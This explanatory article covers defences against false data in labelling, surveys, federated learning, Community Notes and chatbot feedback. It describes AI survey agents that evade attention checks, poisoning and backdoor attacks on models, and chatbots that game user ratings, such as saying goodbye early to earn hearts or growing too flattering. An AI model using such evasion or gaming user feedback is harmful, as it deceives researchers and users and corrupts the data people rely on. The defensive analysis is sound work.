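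Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company's safeguards caught spam before any data reached a client. The leaked documents can't be used to confirm or refute the claim about safeguards, because they cover what contributors submitted, not what Google received or used for training.

### Labelling accounts for sale

Removing a bad worker achieves little if that worker can get another account. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover among people who trade accounts for Outlier and similar platforms. Outlier's pay depends on the worker's country, so an account registered in Europe or North America is worth more than one in Kenya or India.

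One reporter posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome and joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. The man signed up through a residential proxy, which made his traffic appear to come from a home in Spain, and Outlier texted a code to Bartolome's phone. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. The man said he obtained ten working accounts a day this way. The reporter also tried to buy an account from another member, who took $70 and then $30, demanded another $50, and never handed over the account.

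The reporters then advertised for people to work on an Outlier account in return for 40% of its earnings. They spoke to six people in Kenya. One said the owner of a Canadian account was giving him 50%, and another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

AlgorithmWatch never completed a purchase or watched anyone work on a borrowed account, so estimates of the size of the trade rely on the traders' own claims and screenshots. The man with the Canadian account said he avoided suspension by doing good work. If so, quality checks would not expose him. The client would still be wrong about who was answering, which matters if the task needs a Canadian's opinion or a qualified chemist. Outlier said every contributor passes identity verification before starting, but did not directly answer whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks.

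### Contractors who used AI to train OpenAI's models

In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several of them for using AI to do their work. These contractors rate and improve ChatGPT's responses, and OpenAI wants human judgement rather than a model's. Cox spoke to three of them and obtained internal documents, one of which mentions projects with more than 10,000 contractors. Nobody gave a figure for dismissals, but one contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands.

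Other contractors check the work for signs of chatbot use, such as repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and tasks finished very quickly. They may not use AI-text detectors, including GPTZero, which their instructions describe as unreliable, and they must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They must also keep their reasons secret so that workers don't learn what to hide, but this makes it hard for someone wrongly accused to respond.

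One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox a termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

Some bad ratings are deliberate. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox about sometimes choosing the worst response to sabotage training. The contractor doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating prompts.

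### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer, placed unannounced among a contributor's other tasks to test their work. The repair-shop platform could use as gold questions fake reviews written by its own staff and genuine reviews it has confirmed with the customer and an invoice.

Suppose each worker gets ten gold questions, each with two possible labels. Someone who guesses gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts. If the pass mark is eight, there are 45 ways to get exactly eight right, 10 ways to get nine and one way to get ten, so the chance of passing is

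(45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 5.5%

The stricter pass mark keeps out more guessers but also fails many good workers.

| Pass mark out of ten | Guesser, two labels | Guesser, four labels | Careful worker, right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 35% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 0.003% | 74% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 0.04% | 93% |

Someone who guesses at random and can open new accounts would need about 18 attempts on average to pass the two-label test with a pass mark of eight. At 26 cents per phone verification, those attempts would cost less than $5. Adding labels or questions makes the test much harder to pass by guessing.

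The mix of genuine and fake reviews among the gold reviews also matters. If nine in ten are genuine, a worker who labels everything genuine without reading it has a 93% chance of scoring at least eight out of ten, the same as the careful worker. With five genuine reviews and five fakes, this worker always scores five.

Gold questions also need to continue after the first day. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, describes a data order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the work was careful and the rest was padding. A test at the start would have found nothing wrong. If the platform spread 50 gold questions over 1,000 reviews, a worker who followed this pattern and guessed on the padded part would get only about 26 right.

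Workers can share the answers to gold questions, so the platform has to keep replacing the questions, and someone has to establish each new answer. Easy gold questions also fail to catch workers who use chatbots. A worker bribed to mislabel one shop's reviews may also pass by labelling everything else honestly.

### Giving the same task to several people

Overlapping assignments make bribery harder. Suppose the platform employs 100 labellers, sends each review to three of them at random and accepts the majority's label. If a shop owner has bribed ten labellers, they will form a majority on only 2.6% of reviews. The platform has to pay for three labels per review instead of one, although it can save money by sending only some reviews to more than one labeller.

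Having several workers label the same records also makes it possible to estimate how accurate each worker is when nobody knows the right answers. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, to combine doctors' assessments of the same patients. If Ana, Ben and Carla each label the same 1,000 reviews, half of them fake, the method can estimate each person's accuracy from their labels alone.

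| Who disagrees with the other two | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 440 |
| Ana | 120 |
| Ben | 140 |
| Carla | 300 |

The calculation goes like this:

1. Treat the majority's label as correct for now. Ana matches it on 880 reviews, Ben on 860 and Carla on 700, so their provisional accuracies are 88%, 86% and 70%.
2. Use these accuracies to work out the probability that each review is fake, giving more weight to the more accurate workers.
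3. Recalculate each worker's accuracy from these probabilities.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

The accuracy estimates settle at 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Carla, which fits the table. For example, Ana and Ben should agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and the table shows that they agree on 740 of the 1,000 reviews. This version assumes that each worker is as likely to mistake a fake review for a genuine one as to mistake a genuine review for a fake. The full method estimates the two error rates separately, along with the share of reviews that are fake.

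The results can overturn a majority. When Ana disagrees with the other two, the probability that she is right and they are both wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072, and the probability that she is wrong and they are both right is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. Ana is therefore right in 60% of these disagreements, so the method adopts her label. Across all 1,000 reviews, this raises accuracy from 87.6% to 90%, which is no better than using Ana alone. In this example, it is more useful to learn that Carla is only slightly better than a guesser.

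All this depends on workers making their mistakes independently. Suppose Ben and Carla both paste the reviews into the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time. They always agree with each other, and Ana agrees with them 66% of the time. The method would then rate Ben and Carla as 100% accurate and Ana as 66%, and the platform might dismiss its only careful worker. Gold questions guard against this, because Ben and Carla would get only about 70% of them right.

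### Paying for honest answers when nobody knows the truth

Some tasks, such as choosing the more helpful of two chatbot replies, have no right answer, so they can't be used as gold questions. Peer prediction schemes pay each worker according to how their answers compare with other workers' answers. The aim is to make honest effort the most profitable choice.

The simplest scheme pays two workers whenever their labels for a review match, which can reward careless work. Suppose 80% of reviews are genuine and two careful workers are each right 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of reviews, so at $1 per match each earns an average of 82 cents per review. Two workers who label everything genuine each earn the full dollar. Once that habit spreads, a careful worker paired with someone who labels everything genuine earns an average of only 74 cents.

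In 2013 the computer scientists Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway:

bonus = agreement on the same reviews − agreement on different reviews

The last term is how often one worker's label for one review matches the other worker's label for an unrelated review. It is about 62% for the two careful workers, so each earns a bonus of 20 cents per review. Guessing earns nothing. Two workers who always say "genuine" also earn nothing, because they agree just as often on unrelated reviews as on shared ones.

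However, Ben and Carla's chatbot would defeat this scheme too. They would agree on every shared review and on about 53% of unrelated ones, earning a bonus of 47 cents, more than twice what careful workers earn. Any other signal that all workers can see and copy would also let them earn bonuses without doing careful work. Peer prediction is therefore more useful against laziness than against collusion or shared tools, and the platform still needs a way to find out who is using a chatbot.

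### How well detectors recognise AI-written answers

Scale AI's supervisors and OpenAI's reviewers received opposite advice about detectors. For detectors that use only the text, the research mostly supports OpenAI's caution. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested existing detectors on answers to three real surveys. The detectors readily recognised simple uses of AI, but their performance fell towards chance when an AI agent answered the whole survey as an invented person. Combining several behavioural clues improved the average score by 0.14 over the best existing detector, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

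How people enter an answer may be better evidence of chatbot use than the answer itself. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in mid-2025 and recorded their keystrokes, pasting and browser tab switching. Copying and pasting was a relatively reliable sign of chatbot use. The researchers estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific, a survey platform, used a chatbot, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). They had no independent way to confirm which answers came from AI, so these estimates depend on their own rules for identifying suspected use.

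Prolific sells a check that examines over 15 such behaviours. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), written for the company, reports a false-positive rate of 0.6% and a precision of 98.7%, so nearly all the answers flagged in testing did come from AI. As with the checks on ratings, a larger share of flags are wrong when cheating is rare. If only 2% of answers were AI-written and the check caught every one, about 23% of the flagged answers would still be honest. A single flag is therefore enough reason to set aside an answer, but not to dismiss a contributor.

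### AI agents that take surveys by themselves

Surveys traditionally include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "strongly agree", to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent with OpenAI's o4-mini model to see whether it could pass them. The agent received an invented person's age, education, income and politics, and remembered its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It also simulated reading time and mouse movements, and typed its answers one key at a time with plausible typos.

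Westwood ran 20 attention checks 300 times each, with a new persona every time. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of "reverse shibboleth" tasks, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, which are easy for a language model but nearly impossible for most people. This second result is weaker evidence because Westwood had used tasks of this type, but not the attention checks, to refine the agent's instructions.

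Each AI response cost about five cents, while people typically earn $1.50 for a survey, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses per poll would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents.

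Survey firms replied that Westwood had tested questionnaires but not the platforms that recruit people to answer them. Westwood had acknowledged that an attacker would need to create accounts and get the panel to select them. Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, argued that an agent would need a credible account with a long history, and that limits on accounts and surveys make fraud unprofitable. He also objected that Westwood never compared the agent's answers with those of real people. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) lists the firm's protections, which include phone numbers from paid US carriers, matches with public records and limits on how many surveys each person takes.

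Gordon tested seven types of check on 125 people and on five AI agents that each took a survey 25 times.

| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency between paired questions | 30% | 15% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Prolific's own check | 100% | 0% |

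Most of the agents passed the attention checks, which supports Westwood's point about them. The tool with the perfect score is the company's own product, and zero errors among 125 people is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 2%. Prolific also funded a study of 13 survey companies. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it flagged fewer than 1% of responses at 12 companies and about 16% at MTurk. Westwood, who had declined to take part, noted Prolific's financial interest and said nobody outside the firm could verify the results without access to its tool.

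The best later evidence comes from a university study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that people rarely failed and AI agents often did. The most effective test checked for unnatural typing and pasting, and none of the 211 people failed it. Another hid an instruction in transparent text that only an AI would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five tests, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one.

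Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific, statistically similar to the in-person group's rate, to 41% among people recruited through MTurk. Verasight's rate was low, at 8.6%, but significantly higher than the in-person group's. Some who failed may have been people who pasted in answers, and a person who gets help from a chatbot may pass.

One expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that the tests never detected, although it did not attempt reCAPTCHA. Each survey took the agent 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to make money. However, someone who wanted to influence a poll might accept the loss. At that price, 52 false responses would cost $324, not counting the accounts or the work of building the agent.

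Surveys with an open link have no platform to protect them. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers promoted through professional networks and social media in September 2025. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

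### What the checks cost honest workers

Workers have good reason to object to many of these methods. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes Katya, a writer who lost her work to AI and took a job with Mercor. She had to install monitoring software, and the company cancelled the project without warning days after she started. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics, unpaid training and loss of access to work among the problems of US data workers. Remotasks workers told Outsource Accelerator that they often lost their accounts when they tried to resolve pay disputes. Scale AI called payment delays "exceedingly rare".

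People who use AI aren't always trying to cheat. CloudResearch, a survey firm, flagged a new participant for using AI and learned that she was a client who had signed up to see how the platform worked. Other people lose work by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI's lists of workers, which anyone with the link could open, marked some people as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned". Scale AI's country bans were worse than these individual mistakes, and less fair than testing each person's work, because they punished honest Kenyans for what other Kenyans had done.

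A platform can also lose careful workers by judging them on too few test results at a time. Suppose the repair-shop platform gives ten gold questions every week and dismisses anyone who scores below eight. A careful worker who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing each week, but only a 48% chance of passing ten weeks in a row. If the platform instead adds up the results and requires 80 out of 100 after ten weeks, about 99.9% of such workers pass and almost no guessers do. Guessers stay longer under this rule, so the platform should hold back new workers' labels until it has enough results to judge them.

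A platform can pay for work it doesn't use. Xu and Malkin paid every participant $1.25 or $2.50, including those they suspected. A company that pays $35 an hour would attract more guessers if it did this indefinitely, but it can pay suspected contributors for the work they have already done, discard their doubtful labels and stop assigning them new tasks. It can also limit monitoring to the task page and record only whether someone typed or pasted. Blocking pasting is less promising, since data quality on MTurk fell when Xu and Malkin tried it.

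A worker who fails should be able to see at least some of the questions they got wrong and dispute the answers, because gold answers are sometimes wrong. Questions shown to a worker this way can't be used again, so a fair appeal requires a few replacement questions.

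## Limiting how much any contributor can change the model

Some false records, such as a rating of five from an account with a real booking, will pass every check. An operator can still limit their effect on the result, most simply by capping how much each contributor counts.

### Caps and weights

Suppose the repair-shop platform lets the booking company's ratings make up at most a share w of any shop's score. If the shop's other ratings average m and the company submits nothing but fives, the score cannot exceed

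(1 − w) × m + w × 5

With a cap of 10%, the company can raise the shop's average from 3.6 to at most 3.74, whether it submits a hundred ratings or a million. Without the cap, 75 false ratings of 5 would raise the average to 4.2.

Caps also work in federated learning, where phones train a shared model on their own data and send their proposed changes to a server. The server averages these changes but never receives the data, so a dishonest phone could train on a huge number of false records. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that limiting the data per phone was a highly effective defence. On two image tasks, false data did negligible harm when up to 1% of phones were dishonest, even if each used 1,000 times as much data as the average honest phone.

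An owner can get around a per-account cap by opening more accounts, so the platform could also give new accounts less weight. If a new account's rating counts as half a rating, the owner needs 150 accounts instead of 75. This also halves the weight of honest newcomers' ratings, and, as with a waiting period, the owner can avoid it by opening the accounts early.

### Robust averages of many contributions

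Medians and trimmed means fail for star ratings because a fake five-star rating looks the same as an honest one. They are more useful when each contributor submits a long list of numbers, such as a phone's proposed changes to a shared model. With a plain average, one phone can outweigh all the others by sending very large changes.

Norm-bounding is the remedy that takes the least computation. The server measures the length ‖u‖ of each phone's list of changes u, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the length exceeds a limit τ, the server multiplies the whole list by τ/‖u‖. If m of the n phones in a round are dishonest, together they can add a change of length at most mτ/n to the average.

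Other methods discard contributions instead of shrinking them. The trimmed mean discards values separately for each number in the list. Krum keeps only one phone's list per round, and Multi-Krum keeps several. On a photo-recognition task with 1,000 phones and no attack, norm-bounding and the trimmed mean both matched the plain average's accuracy of 86.6%. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the median 84.2%, and Krum only 46.9%. People use their phones differently, so a method that discards most contributions loses what the model could have learned from unusual but honest users.

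When 1% of phones were dishonest, attacks on norm-bounding, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. At 10%, attacks did much more damage, and the more elaborate methods did not reliably protect the model better than norm-bounding. Even when each contributor can make only a small change, those changes add up if many contributors push the model in the same direction.

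### Do laboratory attacks assume too many attackers?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that most research on poisoning federated learning exaggerates the threat. Studies of leading attacks assumed that attackers controlled up to 25% of phones, and studies of defences allowed for up to 50%. Google's keyboard app Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.1% of phones a realistic maximum for attackers who only feed false data to phones, and 0.01% for attackers who break into phones and rewrite the model updates those phones send.

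At these levels, even plain averaging worked fairly well. Accuracy on the photo task fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with false data and to 82.9% with rewritten changes. The server picks a small random group of phones for each round, so many rounds include no dishonest phones.

The objection is convincing for the systems it describes, but it depends on the operator having already dealt with fake accounts. It also applies only to attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. Controlling 0.1% of Gboard's installations would take a million phones, or $25 million at the researchers' estimate of about $25 each. On the repair-shop platform, 0.1% of the ratings is 20 ratings, and 20 accounts at 26 cents each cost $5.20. Twenty false ratings of five would raise the shop's average from 3.6 to 3.83. A new shop with ten ratings and the same starting average would rise to 4.53.

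The argument from percentages is also weaker for backdoors like the one Souly and colleagues planted, which needed about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated six backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions. The server chose phones at random, the phones differed in speed and data, and between 1% and 10% were dishonest. Several attacks that had looked strong in idealised tests became weak or erratic. One succeeded on shopping data only when it also ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator would notice. Others still worked well on images and text.

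These results partly support both sides. However, even the lowest share of false data tested is ten times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, so the experiments don't show what happens at the levels they consider realistic. The defences are also rare in practice. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 11 listed no protection against poisoning.

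### Training many models and letting them vote

Robust averages usually come without a guarantee for any particular answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a method that provides one:

1. Apply a hash function to each record. This is a fixed rule that turns a record into a number, and always gives the same number for the same record. The number decides which of k parts the record goes into.
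2. Train a separate model on each part. Fix all random choices in advance, so that the same records always produce the same model.
3. Put each new question to all k models and return the answer with the most votes. If there is a tie, choose the answer that comes first in a fixed list.

A record's part depends only on the record itself, so an attacker can't move other people's records around. Adding or deleting one record changes one part, which changes one model and therefore at most one vote. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is safe against

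⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

added or deleted records. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 250 models vote 160 to 60 for the top two answers, with the other 30 votes scattered. Each vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. After 49 switches the winner still leads 111 to 109, so 49 false records cannot alter the result. A fiftieth could produce a tie at 110. Altering an existing record can change two models' votes, because the new version may land in a different part, so the guarantee covers only 24 altered records.

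The operator can work this out from the records the platform received, even if some are false. If models trained on those records vote 160 to 60, deleting any 49 of the records would not change the answer. So if no more than 49 records are false, the answer is the same as it would have been without them.

The guarantee is different for each question. If the vote on another question is 130 to 115, it covers only seven records.

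### From false records to dishonest accounts

One account could submit 50 records that land in 50 different parts. The platform can prevent this by hashing the account number instead of the record, which puts everything from one account into the same part. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), the guarantee applies to any kind of object if changing one object affects only one part. With the same 160 to 60 vote, the result is then safe against 49 dishonest accounts, however many records each submits.

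This limit applies to accounts, not people, so its value depends on how much an account costs. Fifty accounts at 26 cents each cost $13. If the platform also requires each account to complete a booking, which costs a dishonest owner a $6 fee, the total is $313. The platform could also hash payment cards so that the limit applies to cards instead of accounts.

The main drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three image tasks, splitting the data by record. The last column gives the number of added or deleted records at which half of the test images still had a guaranteed correct answer.

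| Task | Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Photos of objects | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photos of objects | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so using more parts strengthened the guarantee without weakening the models much. For signs and photos, extra parts weakened the models so much that the guarantee shrank too. In the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, a similar method that guarantees answers against dishonest phones reached 74.2% accuracy on photos, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging.

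The repair-shop platform has too little data to split into 250 parts. Each model would get about 80 ratings for 200 shops, and for a given shop, about two-thirds of the models would have no ratings. Partitioning would suit a much larger platform, or a task that a model can learn from a small sample.

The defence loses much less accuracy if attackers can change only the labels. Each model can then train on all the images without their labels, plus the labels from its own part of the data. On the photo task, this version reached 89.0% accuracy with 1,000 parts and tolerated 392 false labels. Paid labellers are similarly limited, since they cannot choose which reviews they receive.

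### Later work on partitioning

The original guarantee assumes that a single false record can always change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many false labels it would take to change each model's vote. If every model in the 250-model example needed three, an attacker would need at least 150 false labels to change 50 votes.

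On the photo task, ten parts with this calculation tolerated up to 26.5% more false labels than 1,000 parts without it. The main results apply to an idealised type of neural network with infinitely wide layers. The method covers only false labels, so it does not directly help against new false ratings.

There may be little room for a method fundamentally better than partitioning. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partitioning comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if each model learns from its data as efficiently as possible. This result depends on an unproved conjecture, and the constant factor can be large in practice.

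The guarantee describes the worst case, and real attacks may do less harm. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) tested partitioning on a network-management task. Targeted errors stayed below 1% until false records exceeded 15% of the data, but reached 28% when false records made up 40%. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that partitioning also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison.

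### Community Notes and agreement between opponents

Partitioning treats all contributors alike, whereas Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta uses a similar algorithm.

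Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain how it works. The system predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generously the user rates. The terms fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political left and right. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint. X publishes a note only if iₙ exceeds about 0.40.

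X estimates all these values together by matrix factorisation, which looks for the values that best reproduce the table of users' ratings. For each rating r, the method adds up

(r − r̂)² + λᵢ(iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + λ_f(fᵤ² + fₙ²)

and chooses the values that make the total as small as possible. The λ terms discourage large values. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give λᵢ as 0.15 and λ_f as 0.03. A high iₙ therefore costs five times as much as an equally high fₙ, so the method prefers to explain support by viewpoint when it can.

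For example, suppose μ is 0.17, every rater has average generosity, and the raters' positions on the scale are already fixed. If everyone who rates a note is at −0.5 and calls it helpful, the best fit gives an iₙ of about 0.35, and X doesn't publish the note. If the raters are all at −1, iₙ falls to about 0.13. If half are at −0.5 and half at +0.5, viewpoint can't explain their agreement, and iₙ rises to about 0.72. Recruiting more supporters from one side doesn't get the note past the threshold.

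### Faking agreement

An attacker can get around this by controlling accounts that appear to disagree. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 such accounts using X's public code and data. Each account first rated 100 existing notes to reach a chosen position on the scale. The accounts spread out between −0.4 and 0.4, and could then all rate a target note as helpful.

The researchers report that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes (those with below-median scores) over the threshold, assuming accounts can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The figure falls to 7.0% with the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached. Among all notes below the threshold, including those that had nearly reached it, the figure is 27.2%. Fewer than ten ratings could not promote any of the lowest-scoring notes.

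They estimated that promoting one note costs $30.50, for ten phone plans at $3 a month and ten ratings at five cents of labour each. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If raters at −0.5 like a note and someone at −1 dislikes it, the method may infer that people further to the other side would like it even more.

X has since added a check based on ratings it requests from contributors, rather than ones they volunteer. If a note's score on the requested ratings differs too much from its overall score, X doesn't publish the note. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask, so if X asked 1% of users, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000 per note.

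X also looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The study measured attacks on only the core formula, so the real system is probably harder to manipulate. Four of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X's parent company, so they knew the system but also had an interest in its reputation.

### Suppressing helpful notes

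Truong and colleagues studied the opposite attack, in which dishonest raters try to keep helpful notes from appearing. They ran X's code on simulated ratings from 10,750 users. When about 12% of raters marked down every note they considered helpful, the system published no helpful notes. X normally removes raters whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time, but in this case there were enough dishonest raters to shift that outcome.

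When about 20% of raters targeted only one side's notes, they could suppress all of those notes. Under some conditions, such as when honest raters were polarised, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

The objection that this attack is unrealistic has some force here. X's data from June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 accounts, costing about $173,000 a month at $3 each. That would be a large operation, although a political movement might supply real volunteers for free. An attacker targeting one note needs far fewer accounts, as the ten-rating attack shows.

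Another weakness, which Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, is that the standard formula places new users near the middle of the scale until they have rated enough notes. Support from the middle counts towards iₙ because viewpoint can't explain it. The researchers replace iₙ with ρᵤ × iₙ, where ρᵤ measures how closely a user's past ratings follow the estimated quality of notes after allowing for viewpoint. Users with a low ρᵤ have less influence on a note's score.

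On 45 million real ratings from before the 2024 US election, this version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard formula's accuracy on widely rated notes. It also reduced the effect of simulated attacks. However, it learns what counts as quality from the ratings themselves, so attackers who first build a record of sensible ratings could still gain influence.

Unlike partitioning, these methods are not proven to withstand any particular number of dishonest accounts. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) notes that nobody has formally described what this kind of scoring guarantees, so researchers have to find its weaknesses by experiment. The system also keeps changing. In late 2025, X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, and the earlier attack studies did not test this model.

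### When a system keeps learning

A model that retrains every week gives attackers a new chance every week. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out when such a model can still reach the right answer. At each step t, their system chooses the new model w that minimises

Lₜ(w) + ½‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²

where Lₜ is the error on the latest batch of data and the second term penalises moving away from the previous model. The operator can make this penalty stronger for some parts of the model than for others.

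The result depends on how often the attacker poisons a batch, how large the changes are, and whether they push in a consistent direction.

| Poisoned batches | Size of changes | Consistent direction? | Can the model still learn correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of all batches | Limited | Yes | No guarantee |
| A fixed share of all batches | Unlimited | Either | No guarantee |
| A fixed number, however long training lasts | Unlimited | Either | Yes, with a check on each update |
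| A fixed share of all batches | Limited | No | Yes, and faster with a suitable penalty |

"No guarantee" means that no choice of penalty works in every case, though some attacks may still fail. The positive results assume a simpler setting in which the model is linear, the right answer never changes and the attacker alters only labels.

A sudden large change in the model could come from a poisoned batch or from an honest batch correcting earlier poison. Hu and Duan check each update by combining it with the previous one into a score that cancels out the effect of everything before them. If the score is far above its recent average, the system undoes both updates, because the score doesn't show which one was poisoned. With K poisoned batches out of T, the remaining error is roughly proportional to K²/T.

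The researchers tested the check on two image tasks, each with 10 poisoned batches out of 100. It detected every attack. On one task, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. An operator who watched only ordinary accuracy figures could have missed the poisoning on that task. The check wastes honest data because it discards a neighbouring batch along with each poisoned one.

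A shop owner who adds two false ratings of five every week falls into the first row of the table. The changes are small, frequent and always in the same direction, so the shop appears to be steadily improving. Discarding suspicious updates doesn't help when nearly every update is slightly poisoned, so the platform has to rely on caps and on the cost of each account.

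## Learning from user ratings and testing each update before release

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on a chatbot's replies can harm a model that learns from them, even though they seem safer than star ratings because users judge the replies but do not write them. Researchers have used such ratings to plant false claims in a small model. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that was too flattering, probably partly because of honest users' ratings.

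### How ratings retrain a chatbot

Many developers first train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much users will like a reply. The chatbot then writes several replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried this at Meta with users' heart reactions to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. Their reward model learned from a million examples, 10% of them with hearts. In actual use, people heart only about one reply in 1,000, so someone who hearts ten replies adds as many hearts as ordinary users do over 10,000 replies.

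The researchers combined this reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety, which they had trained on expert annotators' judgements. They then compared three versions of the chatbot with live users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Down 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | Up 28% | Down 16% | 2.8% |

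People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the highest weight began saying goodbye to people who had not finished talking.

Each version answered about a million prompts, and the baseline earned roughly 1,000 hearts. The 9.7% gain therefore came from about 97 extra hearts, which a few dishonest accounts could have supplied.

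Other methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the rated replies. One of them, KTO, tries to reduce this loss for each rated reply:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The value r is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, and z measures how far the model has moved in general. β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

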